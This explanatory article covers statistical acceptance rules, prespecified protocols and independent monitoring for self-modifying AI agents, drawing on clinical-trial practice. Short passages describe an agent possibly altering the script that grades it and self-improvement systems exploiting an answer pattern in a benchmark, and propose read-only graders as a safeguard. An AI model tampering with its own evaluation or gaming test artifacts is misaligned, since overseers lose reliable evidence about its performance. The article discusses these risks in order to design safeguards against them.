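# Independent monitoring and prespecified rules for judging AI systems that modify themselves

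## How self-modifying agents keep or reject changes, and what clinical trials offer

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that rewrites parts of itself and keeps the rewrites that seem to help. Most current examples are language models that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, by calling tools and reading their output. After each rewrite, a person or program must decide whether the new version is better or just scored well by chance. Drug trials raise a similar problem, because evidence arrives patient by patient and the people who run a trial have reasons to act on early results that may not last. To guard against this, medical statisticians developed the practices of writing down the decision rules before any results exist and showing unfinished results only to people who do not run the trial. Developers can use both practices for software, though parts of the comparison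 with drug trials do not hold well.

### What changes, and how the loop runs

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of an agent that can change into four groups: model weights (the numbers set by training), context (the prompt and any memory carried between tasks), tools, and architecture (the program that decides what runs when). The survey counts a change as self-evolution only if it lasts and comes from the agent's own experience, so following a new instruction for one conversation does not qualify.

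Many current systems leave the model's weights alone and edit the harness, the software around the model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four parts: the code that manages context and memory, the code that steers the agent (by breaking repetitive loops, for instance), the interface through which the model acts, and the checks that run before the agent declares a task finished.

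The cycle is similar whichever part of the agent changes. The version in use is the *incumbent*. A *proposer*, which may be the agent itself, another model or a search procedure, produces a changed version called the *candidate*, which is frozen before testing. Both versions run on a set of test tasks, and an *acceptance rule* determines from the results whether to adopt the candidate or keep the incumbent.

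Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe a system that follows this cycle closely. The model and the grader stay fixed, and the agent edits only its own harness. Before the run starts, the researchers split the tasks in two. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, they used 67 tasks as *development data*, from which the proposer may learn, and 33 as *confirmation data*, which only the acceptance rule uses. One round then goes like this:

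1. The incumbent attempts the tasks. For each failure on the development data, the system records what the grader rejected, which behaviour of the agent was involved and how that behaviour contributed. It groups failures that match on all three.
2. The same model, running inside the incumbent harness, proposes several small and distinct edits. Each targets one group of failures and comes with a note of its expected effect and its risks.
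3. Each candidate attempts every task twice. The system accepts an edit if the number of passes falls on neither set of tasks and rises on at least one. It merges compatible accepted edits into the next incumbent and logs the rest.

The edits can be mundane. One model's accepted changes were instructions for the agent to create the required output file early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Overall pass rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, in the best case from 44.4% to 85.0%.

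A gain of forty points is too large to attribute to luck. But the same results include a rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the 33 confirmation tasks, which at two attempts per task is one extra pass in 66 attempts. The acceptance rule cannot distinguish between the two gains. The confirmation scores also somewhat overstate the final harness's performance, because the same 33 tasks helped to select it. The published algorithm never compares the merged harness with its predecessor, so it could miss interference between two edits that each passed alone. Zhang and colleagues say that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates.

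### Why a higher score is weak evidence

The rule in *Self-Harness* is stricter than the common one. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, compare the acceptance rules of many systems and report that most keep a revision when it raises an average validation score. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes the usual rule as "keep it if the score went up". *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) requires only that the score not fall, so a tie passes.

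Suppose an agent is tested on 40 questions, the number ZayxShawn used, and the candidate change is a rewording of the prompt that makes the agent neither better nor worse. The rewording will still alter some outcomes. Suppose it alters 8. Because the change has no merit, each altered outcome is a coin toss between a win, where the incumbent failed and the candidate passes, and a loss, where the reverse happens. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns, and wins outnumber losses in the 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 patterns with five, six, seven or eight wins. The worthless candidate therefore comes out ahead, and is accepted, with probability 93/256, or about 36%.

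Another 70 patterns are ties, so a rule that also accepts ties lets through 163 of 256, or 64%. The two-part rule in *Self-Harness* still passes a worthless edit with probability 85/256, or 33%, if four of the eight altered outcomes fall in each set of tasks. Even an exact copy of the agent can alter eight outcomes on a second run and pass just as often, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

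A longer test makes this worse. With 80 questions and 16 altered outcomes, ties are rarer and the worthless candidate wins 40% of the time. More questions help to identify candidates that are worse, but a rule that accepts any positive difference will still accept close to half of the changes that neither help nor harm. ZayxShawn's experiments with small models, discussed in a later section, produced many false acceptances under this rule.

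Statisticians have standard terms for fixing this problem. The *null hypothesis* is the default assumption that a developer needs evidence to reject, here that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. A developer who cares only about gains of some useful size can use a stricter standard. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), for example, counts an acceptance as false unless the true improvement exceeds a chosen threshold. The *false positive rate* is the probability that a rule accepts a candidate when the null hypothesis is true. *Power* is the probability that the rule accepts a real improvement of a given size.

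The two conflict. Suppose a good candidate changes the outcome on one question in five, and three-quarters of those changes are improvements, for a true gain of 10 percentage points. The table gives the binomial probabilities for three rules.

| Rule | Test questions | False positive rate | Power for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wins than losses among 8 altered outcomes | 40 | 36% | 89% |
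| At least 7 wins among 8 | 40 | 3.5% | 37% |
| At least 22 wins among 32 | 160 | 2.5% | 85% |

Requiring seven wins out of eight cuts false acceptances by a factor of ten but also rejects nearly two-thirds of the real improvements. Keeping both error rates low takes more questions, in this case four times as many. A longer test becomes worthwhile once the rule requires more than a positive difference.

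The arithmetic relies on a *paired comparison*, in which both versions attempt the same questions and only those with different results count. If each version had its own 40 questions and a true pass rate of 50%, their scores would typically differ by about 11 points by chance alone. If they share 40 questions and their results differ on 8, the typical chance difference is about 7 points, because neither version can get an easier set.

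A *confidence bound* puts a number on the same caution. A lower 95% bound on a gain is calculated by a method whose result falls below the true gain in 95% of repeated tests. On 40 questions, five wins and three losses give an estimated gain of 5 points and, by the usual approximation, a lower bound of about minus 7. Seven wins and one loss give an estimate of 15 points and a lower bound of about plus 4. A rule requiring a lower bound above zero rejects the first candidate and accepts the second. Bounds that avoid the approximation can be very wide. At a 5% risk of error, the general formula that Hamm and Zhang use gives a margin of error of 43 points either way on 40 questions. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 2,950 questions.

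### What a trial adds

Drug trials use the same statistics but add rules about who decides what, and when. The *protocol* is a written plan, fixed before the first patient enters, that specifies the patients, the treatment, the outcome used to judge the treatment and the analysis. A *control group* receives the existing treatment or a placebo, and patients are assigned to groups at random. *Blinding* keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing which treatment a patient has had, so that their hopes do not bias the results.

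An *interim analysis* is a look at the comparison before all the data are in. It can spare patients an inferior treatment by letting a trial stop early for clear benefit. But FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that changing a trial's size in response to the effect seen so far can more than double the false positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. E20 is a draft guideline by an international council of drug regulators and companies, which the US Food and Drug Administration put out for comment. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because trials stop when the data happen to look extreme.

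The regulators' answer is to plan interim analyses in advance. E20 defines an *adaptive design* as one whose protocol permits "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on interim results. The protocol states when the analyses will happen, which changes they may trigger and by what rule. A change that someone thinks of only after seeing surprising results falls outside the definition, even if the trial's own monitors suggest it.

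In many trials, a *monitoring committee* independent of the people running the trial reads the interim results and recommends whether to continue. This independence matters because researchers who know how a trial is going may unintentionally approach different kinds of patients or favour one of the groups, according to *Reporting*, a page in PANDA, an online guide to adaptive trials hosted by the University of Sheffield.

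Some agent developers already do something similar. *MedRSI* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent that builds new tools for itself. A promising tool goes into an experimental pool, where it builds a record on later groups of patients while diagnosis continues with the stable toolkit. It joins that toolkit only after a set trial period. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for freezing each candidate update and taking a digital fingerprint of it before anyone draws the test samples. It also calls for separating the service that generates candidates from the one that audits them. These measures serve the same purposes as a fixed treatment and an independent assessor in a clinical trial.

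| Clinical trial | Self-modifying agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental treatment | Candidate | One treatment against a long series |
| Control group | Incumbent, on the same questions | The incumbent changes after every acceptance |
| Patients | Test questions | Developers reuse questions; a trial enrols new patients |
| Sponsor (the company behind the drug) | Developer, together with the proposer | The proposer may be the agent under test |
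| Protocol | Acceptance rule and test plan | The plan cannot list candidates that do not exist yet |
| Outcome assessor | Grader | The agent may be able to reach the grader |
| Blinding | Hiding confirmation data and detailed results from the proposer | Each decision still gives something away |
| Interim analysis | Checking scores partway through a test | A look costs almost nothing, so looks multiply |
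| Monitoring committee | A separate person or service that reads the results and returns a decision | The same developer often controls both |
| Adaptive design | Kinds of change that the developer approves in advance | A kind of change covers many untested versions |

### Where the comparison strains

A clinical trial tests one treatment, which normally stays the same from the first patient to the last. Even in an adaptive trial, researchers choose from a short list set at the outset; a recurring example in E20 starts with two doses and drops one partway through. The developer of a self-modifying agent can fix the acceptance rule in advance but not the candidate changes, because each one depends on what happened to earlier ones. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes this limit for AI agents that analyse data. It finds that adaptive trial designs,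 which allow prespecified changes within one trial, and related methods do not directly guarantee a false positive rate for a system that keeps revising its models, tools and decision rules.

Software tests are also cheap to run, and testing a bad candidate in a sandbox harms no patient. A developer can run both versions on the same question from the same starting state, which is seldom possible with two treatments and one patient. On a single comparison, an agent developer therefore has little excuse for collecting weaker evidence than a drug company does. But new candidates are also easy to produce, which gives worthless ones more chances to pass. Under the rule "keep it if the score went up", there is a 74% chance that at least one of three worthless proposals gets through. Requiring seven wins out of eight raises the average number of worthless proposals tested until one is accepted from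 about 3 to about 28. A drug company would need decades to run 28 trials, but an agent may get through 28 proposals in an afternoon. A false positive rate that is tolerable for one trial can therefore be far too high for one step of a loop.

The difference with the least precedent in medicine is that a self-modifying agent may be able to affect its own test. An agent that can run commands and change files may be able to alter the script that grades it, and the part of the harness that checks finished work, which the agent may legitimately rewrite, can be close to the grader. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox for this reason. That stops tampering, but every acceptance or rejection still gives the proposer a little information about questions it has never seen. Trials have a mild form of the same leak. When a committee drops one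 treatment partway through, doctors and patients can guess the interim results, and PANDA ranks the resulting bias as the hardest to control.

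## Writing the acceptance criteria before any results are seen

An acceptance rule limits false acceptances only if the developer fixes it before seeing the candidate's results. Suppose a developer tests a worthless candidate on five unrelated measures, each with a false positive rate of 2.5%, and then judges it by whichever measure gave the best result. The chance of a false acceptance is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. Choosing the comparison, the tasks or the treatment of crashed runs after seeing the results also raises the chance of a false acceptance, and is harder to spot because each choice can look reasonable.

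### What the draft trial guideline asks for

Section 3.2 of the E20 draft from FDA asks the sponsor of an adaptive trial to fix several things in advance, on top of the usual contents of a protocol:

- the number and timing of interim analyses, and the statistical methods that produce their results
- the type of change they may trigger, and the rule that will govern it
- the methods for the final analysis
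- the measures that protect the trial from leaked results

If the trial might drop a dose or narrow its population, the sponsor must also fully define every question the trial could end up answering.

E20 sometimes allows the sponsor to depart from the planned rule. In its two-dose example, the plan is to keep the more effective dose. At the interim analysis, the doses look equally effective, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, so the people deciding may reasonably prefer the lower one. E20 generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid after such a departure, and a plan that names the factors that could justify one. If a method is valid only when the sponsor follows the rule exactly, the protocol has to say so.

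For an agent, the protocol can let reviewers reject a passing candidate for reasons nobody foresaw, because doing so cannot add a false acceptance. It should give them no discretion to accept a failing candidate, because that could add one.

E20 also expects a "clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design, including a comparison with non-adaptive alternatives. Drug companies and European industry groups praised the guideline overall but objected that this takes more effort than justifying a non-adaptive design, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). ACRO, an association of companies that run trials, told the European regulator EMA that the lack of an international guideline had held back adaptive designs, and asked for a final text that encourages innovation. The extra effort matters less for agent developers, who can justify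 a rule once and use it for many candidates.

E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, on the council's June 2026 assembly, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. The council planned to meet again on 17 and 18 November. The summary of RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, which covers the announcement of 19 November, reports the adoption of a different guideline and does not mention E20. Anyone relying on the draft should check for a final text.

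### What to test, and on which tasks

A protocol for an agent starts by specifying exactly what the developer will adopt. Usually this is one frozen version, but some systems also rewrite the procedure that produces versions. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) describes a system in which one language model works at three levels. It performs tasks inside a harness, rewrites that harness, and rewrites its strategy for rewriting the harness. The code that runs the top level stays fixed, and the agent cannot control the scores or how the data is divided.

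In such a system, a new rewriting strategy needs a different test from a new harness, because the developer is adopting a procedure rather than a single version. One harness produced by the new strategy is a sample of one, however many tasks it attempts. The developer would have to run the old and new strategies several times each from the same starting point and compare the resulting harnesses.

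A version that performs its tasks well can also be bad at proposing further changes. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the first change improves the agent's work but leaves it unable to generate any further change that qualifies. If the agent writes its own candidates, a test of its task performance therefore doesn't show how good its later proposals will be.

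The protocol next defines the population of tasks and how to sample from it. A benchmark can represent the real work poorly. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found this with LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for development, one option stated that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was correct every time. Three different self-improvement systems found the pattern and wrote it into the agent. The separate test questions had the same pattern, so one small model with its evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions containing that option, but only 22 of the other 71. Keeping the test questions hidden could not reveal the problem, because both sets came from the same source. It is safer to define the tasks by the work the agent will do, such as handling bug reports from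 its users, and to sample from those.

Subodh Lonkar points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that treating tasks from one user or session as independent can understate the uncertainty in the results. If a developer draws 15 tasks from each of 40 code repositories, and results within a repository have a correlation of just 0.05, the 600 tasks carry about as much information as 350 independent ones.

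### Giving the comparator the same budget

The comparator is normally the incumbent, but running it unchanged can make the comparison unfair. A candidate may score higher only because it makes five attempts at each task and submits the best. The developer could get that gain without self-modification by letting the incumbent do the same.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much this matters on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran each method for five rounds with each of three models. In one condition, the model judged its own work. In the other, it saw the benchmark's test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The table gives average pass rates.

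| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the answer, original harness | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five rounds of harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |

When harness evolution can use test results, it seems to add more than 11 points over a single attempt, but five attempts without evolution add more than 14. When Wang and colleagues ran the evolved harness once per task, it passed 69.7% of them, just 2 points above the original. They also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average pass rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

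An equal budget can also favour the system that modifies itself. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, Wang and colleagues allowed each agent 2,000 actions. Agents that could rewrite their harness as they played averaged 77.5 points with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for agents that could revise only their approach. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 38.2 and 21.1. The games left much more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback, so better tools could help more.

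The budget to match depends on what the developer is adopting. If a version will be reused, the search happens only once, so a fair comparison gives each version the same compute per task. Ding and colleagues measure this in calls or tokens. If the evolved harness uses ten times as many calls, they may run the original ten times and combine the answers, such as by majority vote. On CREATE, a test of creative association, this recovered 49% of the apparent gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, and for a smaller open model the scaled-up original beat the evolved harness. If an agent rewrites itself afresh for every task, the search uses compute each time and belongs in the budget.

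The versions being compared also need the same feedback. In the table, five independent attempts score 72.3% when the model picks its own best answer and 82.0% when it is picked using the tests. If only one version has access to the tests, the comparison partly measures access to the answers.

### How large a gain, and on how many tasks

The *primary measure* is the result a candidate has to improve, such as the share of bugs whose hidden tests pass after the repair. The protocol also states the smallest gain worth having, since every change carries some risk and cost. The strictest rule requires the lower confidence bound on the gain to exceed this minimum. A candidate whose true gain equals the minimum will then nearly always fail, so the developer has to plan the test around a larger gain.

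The minimum gain required strongly affects the sample size. Suppose a candidate changes the outcome on one task in five, for a true gain of 8 percentage points, and the rule allows a false positive rate of 2.5%. By the usual approximation, a 90% chance of accepting this candidate requires about 320 tasks if the lower bound on the gain must exceed zero, about 570 if it must exceed 2 points, and about 2,260 if it must exceed 5.

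Crashed and unfinished runs need their own rule. A candidate that solves 300 of 600 tasks and runs out of time on 100 scores 50% if timeouts count as failures and 60% if the analyst drops them. Crashes, timeouts and refusals are part of an agent's behaviour, so they should normally count as failures. If the test machine itself breaks, the fairest course is to rerun both versions, and the person ordering the rerun should not know which version was affected.

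### Lonkar's rule: one gain, no excessive loss

A candidate can gain on the primary measure and get worse at something else. Lonkar handles this with an acceptance rule in three parts. For each measure, the developer calculates a lower bound L on the true difference between the candidate and its comparator. L is the observed average difference, minus an allowance for chance and another for possible grader error (the subject of a later section). The developer adopts the candidate only if:

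1. L ≥ δ on at least one primary measure, where δ is the minimum useful gain over the incumbent;
2. L ≥ −ε on every protected capability, where ε is the non-inferiority margin and the comparison is with a fixed reference version, so that small losses cannot build up unseen as incumbents change;
3. every hard constraint holds.

The developer sets δ and ε for each measure before the test. Suppose δ is 2 points and ε is 5. An observed gain of 7 points with an allowance of 3.5 gives L = 3.5, which passes because it is above δ. On a protected capability, the results must rule out a loss greater than ε. An observed loss of 3 points with an allowance of 2.5 gives L = −5.5, which fails even though the observed loss is within the 5-point margin.

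A higher score cannot make up for violating a hard constraint, such as a tool permission, a limit on data access, a spending ceiling or a required approval. Lonkar wants each check to have a stated input, a pass condition, a version, an owner and a consequence for failure. Where a violation would be unacceptable, a machine-learned classifier may help sort cases but should not be the only safeguard.

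The rule has three outcomes: pass, fail and inconclusive. A candidate fails if it breaks a constraint or the evidence shows that it misses a requirement. The result is inconclusive if there is too little evidence to tell. The incumbent stays in place after either a failure or an inconclusive result, but the log should record the two separately, because an inconclusive candidate may be worth a larger test. The developer may add tasks to the current test only if the plan provided for it.

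The first condition requires a gain on only one primary measure, so the others can fall without limit unless the developer also lists them as protected. Having several primary measures also gives a worthless candidate several chances to pass by luck, so their tests have to share the permitted error. Lonkar divides the error among all the tests, including the protected ones, which is stricter than a single decision requires. A candidate that damages a protected capability is accepted only if the test of that capability wrongly passes it, so each protected test can use the full error rate.

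Lonkar's bounds assume nothing about how often outcomes change, so they need many test tasks. With three measures and a total error of 5%, holding the allowance for chance to 5 points takes about 4,200 tasks per measure for the first candidate. The usual approximation needs about an eighth of that if one outcome in five changes. Lonkar has tried the rule only in simulation. With 5,000 test tasks and 5,000 grader checks per measure, the rule accepted only 53% of candidates whose true gain was 25 points, even with an unbiased grader.

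### The two-gate rule: repairs must outweigh possible damage

Cai and colleagues divide the tasks by whether the incumbent fails or succeeds on them. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. The first gate concerns the *failed-task contribution*, which is the average improvement on failed tasks multiplied by Z. It measures how much those repairs add to the overall score. The second gate limits the average size of the change on tasks already solved, whether up or down, to a maximum δ. (This is a different δ from Lonkar's.)

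In the worst case, every change on the solved tasks is a loss, which lowers the overall score by (1 − Z)δ. The candidate is therefore certain to be better on average if its failed-task contribution exceeds that amount. With a failure rate of 40% and an allowed change of 0.05, the contribution must exceed 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Out of 1,000 tasks, the incumbent solves 600 and the candidate might lose 30 of them, so it has to solve more than 30 of the 400 tasks the incumbent failed, an average improvement of more than 7.5 percentage points on those tasks.

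A real test only estimates these quantities, so the full rule adds room for error. The developer sets a threshold τ for the estimated contribution, and τ must satisfy

τ > e_L + (1 − Z + e_Z)(δ + e_D),

where Z is now the estimated failure rate and the three e terms bound the errors in the contribution, the failure rate and the change on solved tasks. If each error could be as large as 0.02, the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.02 + 0.62 × 0.07, or about 0.063. The candidate now has to improve by about 16 points on the failed tasks.

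The first gate can be unreliable if the developer sorts tasks by a single run of the incumbent and reuses that run as the incumbent's score. Some of the failures in that run will have been bad luck, so even an exact copy of the incumbent will seem to repair some of them. In their experiment, Cai and colleagues avoided this by sorting the tasks first and then running both agents three more times.

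The validation test in that experiment was too small, and it appears to have rejected many changes that met the target. The experiment used DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, and three ways of generating changes, with 96 outputs from each. On separate tasks with repeated runs, between 26% and 39% of the outputs appeared to meet the target, though the margins of error were wide. The original validation, on 48 tasks per group, passed two of 96 outputs from one method and none from the others. One rejected candidate had an estimated contribution of 0.146, but its lower bound was 0.038, short of the required 0.05. Further runs confirmed that it was a real improvement. The target was also loose, because it allowed a change of 0.50 on solved tasks. At that setting, a contribution of 0.05 guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time.

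The two-gate rule also has a performance ceiling. As the incumbent improves, fewer failures remain to repair, but a candidate's repairs must still outweigh the largest loss allowed on everything else. For pass-or-fail tasks and δ = 0.05, no candidate can be approved once the incumbent passes about 95% of tasks, even with perfect measurement. A combined measurement error of 0.05 lowers the ceiling to about 90%.

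To get past it, Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that replaces the allowed change with the candidate's measured loss, plus a margin for error. In the earlier example, a measured loss of 0.01 on solved tasks would reduce the required contribution from 0.03 to 0.006, not counting the margins. Very good agents still need many test runs under any rule. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs needed to confirm an improvement.

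Lonkar's rule and the two-gate rule miss different kinds of damage. A candidate could lose a whole category of work that makes up 5% of the solved tasks and still pass a second gate set at 0.05. Lonkar's rule would catch that loss if the developer had listed the category as protected, but it doesn't protect capabilities that nobody listed. A developer can use both rules, protecting the most important abilities by name and limiting overall damage to solved tasks.

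### A sample protocol for a coding agent

The example below follows Lonkar's structure with the cheaper approximate bounds. The agent repairs bugs for the customers of a code-hosting company.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | One frozen version: model, prompts, tools and harness code, identified by a digital fingerprint |
| Comparators | The incumbent for the primary measure; version 1.0, as the reference version, for protected capabilities |
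| Budget | Same model for all versions. If the candidate uses over 10% more tokens per task in development runs, each comparator gets extra attempts to match and chooses among them using only the tests visible in the repository |
| Tasks | 600 bug reports from 600 different repositories, drawn at random after the freeze from reports the proposer has never seen |
| Primary measure | Share of bugs repaired, judged by hidden tests; lower bound on the gain above 2 points |
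| Protected capabilities | Adding a small feature; updating an outdated library. 600 tasks each, from different repositories; lower bound above −5 points on both |
| Analysis | Average paired difference minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated once, after all runs finish |
| Failed runs | Crashes, timeouts and refusals count as failures. After a machine fault, both versions rerun once |
| Missing results | Failure for the candidate, success for the comparator; test void if over 2% of tasks are missing |
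| Hard constraints | No unapproved network access; no writing outside the working copy; no changes to tests, graders or logs. One breach means rejection |
| Decision | Adopt if every condition holds; otherwise keep the incumbent and record "rejected" or "inconclusive". A repeat test needs new tasks and counts as a new candidate |
| Error allowance | 2.5% for this candidate, charged to the error budget for the whole run |

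The primary test has about 92% power if the true gain is 8 points and one outcome in five changes. Each protected test has about 97% power if the candidate does no harm and one outcome in ten changes. A good candidate must pass all three tests, so its chance of acceptance is about 87% if the results are independent. Each additional protected test lowers that chance. The whole evaluation takes 3,600 task attempts if no version needs extra ones. Stopping early would save some attempts but requires its own boundaries, which a later section describes.

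The protocol also needs a rule for how it can be changed. In this example, a named owner outside the team that runs the proposer may amend it, with a second person's signature. The proposer has no write access to the file, which matters most when the proposer is the agent itself. The owner may amend the protocol for a candidate until someone draws its confirmation tasks, provided the owner has not seen any result, even a partial one, comparing the candidate with its comparators on confirmation data. Later amendments apply only from the next candidate. If a candidate narrowly fails and the owner then relaxes the threshold, the old results cannot count towards a second attempt.

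The one exception is a new reason for rejection, such as an unforeseen security flaw, which the owner may add at any time.

The sample size can also change during a test if the protocol specifies how. E20 recommends basing such changes on blinded data where possible. For an agent, a program could report how many tasks had different outcomes under the two versions without revealing which version did better. If 30% differ instead of the expected 20%, keeping 90% power on the primary measure takes about 860 tasks instead of 570. E20 warns that the usual analysis can produce too many false positives after such a change in some non-inferiority trials, so the developer should check by simulation that the protected tests keep their error rate.

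## Choosing who may see results before the decision

A protocol fixes the rule, but the people running a test still make small decisions, and they may make them differently if they know which version is ahead. The sample protocol for the coding agent uses 600 tasks, requires a gain of more than 2 points, and reruns both versions if a test machine breaks. Suppose the candidate fails half its tasks, and a second run of the same version changes one outcome in five. Someone who can see the scores picks 30 tasks that the candidate failed, blames the machine, perhaps sincerely, and orders reruns. The candidate now passes about six of them, while the incumbent does about as well on them as before. That adds one point to the measured gain, and a candidate whose true gain is 2 points now passes the test about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

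Drug trials deal with this by taking comparative results away from everyone who can influence the trial and giving them to a monitoring committee.

### How a monitoring committee works

A clinical trial's monitoring committee often has three to seven members, including doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. The sponsor usually appoints them before the trial starts. FDA's 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, recommends members without serious conflicts of interest. This excludes people with a large financial stake in the result, and it normally excludes the sponsor's employees and the doctors enrolling patients. A scientific commitment can also be a conflict, for example if a member has built a career on the treatment.

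The committee works under a written charter. Section 5.1 of FDA's E20 draft says the charter should cover the content and frequency of reports, the meeting schedule, the statistical plan, confidentiality procedures and how the committee makes recommendations. The sponsor should also go through any planned adaptations with the committee before the trial, so that members can question a rule before they know whom it favours.

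Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's staff and the lead investigators can discuss enrolment, missing data and results pooled across all patients with the committee. They then leave, and the committee reads the results for each treatment group in the closed session.

A separate statistical group prepares that closed report. Under E20, the group should share no members with the committee and do no other work on the trial. Ideally, it should also come from outside the sponsor, which best protects the trial. The trial's regular statisticians would be a poor choice because they answer questions from the trial team and may have to settle details of the final analysis. E20 strongly recommends that only the committee and this group see unblinded interim data.

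The committee can recommend stopping a trial but normally cannot stop it. The sponsor decides, as it is legally responsible for the trial and may have information the committee lacks, such as results from another study. E20 has the committee send its recommendation to designated people at the sponsor who are separate from the trial team. They can usually act on it without seeing any results, because "continue" or "enrol 400 more patients" needs no explanation. If the committee recommends stopping early, it may pass on the main efficacy and safety results so that the sponsor can decide.

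The 2006 guidance is still in force. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is meant to replace it, but in July 2026 the agency still described it as a draft that was not in effect. E20 was also a draft in mid-2026. The documents all call for a committee that is independent of the people who run the trial. FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs lets a sponsor set up a second committee for complex adaptations, so that the monitoring committee can concentrate on safety. E20 describes a single committee that does both jobs, provided its members have the expertise.

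### Hiding more than the scores

Section 3.5 of E20 explains why the secrecy is so strict. If doctors and patients hear that a treatment looks weak halfway through a trial, they may take an unreliable early estimate as proof that it does not work. Enrolment then falls, patients drop out or stop taking the drug, and the final result becomes hard to interpret. FDA's draft calls such effects "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". The draft still strongly recommends hiding the totals for each group in open-label trials, where everyone knows who received which treatment.

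E20 calls for hiding those totals even when the groups are labelled only A and B. Such labels are not enough for an agent either. If the incumbent passed about 50% of tasks in its last three tests, and a progress page shows version A at 50% and version B at 57%, the team can guess that B is the candidate.

Changing the size of a test can also reveal interim results. Suppose a program uses the interim gain to set the final number of tasks, aiming for 90% power at that gain. With the sample protocol's 2-point minimum gain and outcomes changing on one task in five, an 8-point gain requires about 570 tasks and a 7-point gain about 820. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the test grow to 820 tasks can work out that the interim gain was about 7 points.

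E20 suggests using rules under which many different results lead to the same change. If the program can choose only 600 or 1,200 tasks, someone who sees it choose 1,200 can infer only that the interim gain was below about 8 points. The sponsor can also put the exact rule in a confidential appendix to the charter and tell trial sites that enrolment is continuing without giving the new target.

Some of these concerns matter less for software, because test items such as bug reports don't react to news that the candidate is behind. If a test has a fixed length, runs without human help and finishes in an hour, an early look at the scores does little harm as long as nobody can change anything. Secrecy matters more when people grade the answers, when someone can order reruns or extend the test, or when the proposer is already working on the next candidate.

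### Two trials in which results got out

The LIGHT trial shows how an early result can mislead. It tested naltrexone–bupropion, a weight-loss treatment, in 8,910 overweight or obese patients at raised risk of heart disease. The main outcome was cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. The plan included an analysis after about a quarter of the expected events, to rule out a doubling of the risk. The analysis ruled this out, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2014 while the trial continued. Orexigen, the sponsor, needed this result for its application, so some people at the company had to see it.

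On 3 March 2015, Orexigen disclosed the interim figures in a securities filing, after obtaining a patent that relied on them. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues later published the results in *JAMA* (2016). The middle row below is the second analysis minus the first.

| Period | Patients with an event, placebo | Patients with an event, drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
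| Between the two analyses | 43 | 55 | |
| Up to 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |

The hazard ratio of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90) means that events occurred at a 41% lower rate on the drug, so the benefit looked convincing. But the analysis was meant to rule out serious harm, and a company has much less reason to publicise an early result that looks bad. In the next period, more patients had events on the drug than on placebo.

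After the disclosure, the trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and the sponsor agreed. The trial therefore never completed its main test of whether the drug raised the risk by more than 40%. Nissen and colleagues concluded that answering that question would require a new trial.

In AstraZeneca's US trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, the problem was a selective announcement. On 22 March 2021, the company reported 79% efficacy against symptomatic disease, based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants in a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. The monitoring board had seen later cases. That night it wrote to the company and the government agencies supporting the trial, saying that efficacy on the newer data was between 69% and 74%. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had convened the board, then announced that the company's information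 "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data".

Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca reported 76% efficacy, based on 190 cases. The full trial report by Falsey and colleagues, published later that year, gave 74% from 203 cases. AstraZeneca had used its planned cut-off date, and the five-point drop from the first announcement to the full report did not change the case for the vaccine. But the company had presented an older, more favourable figure when more recent data existed. Under E20, sponsors of trials that stop early should report both the interim analysis and an analysis of all available data. Doing the same here would have avoided the dispute.

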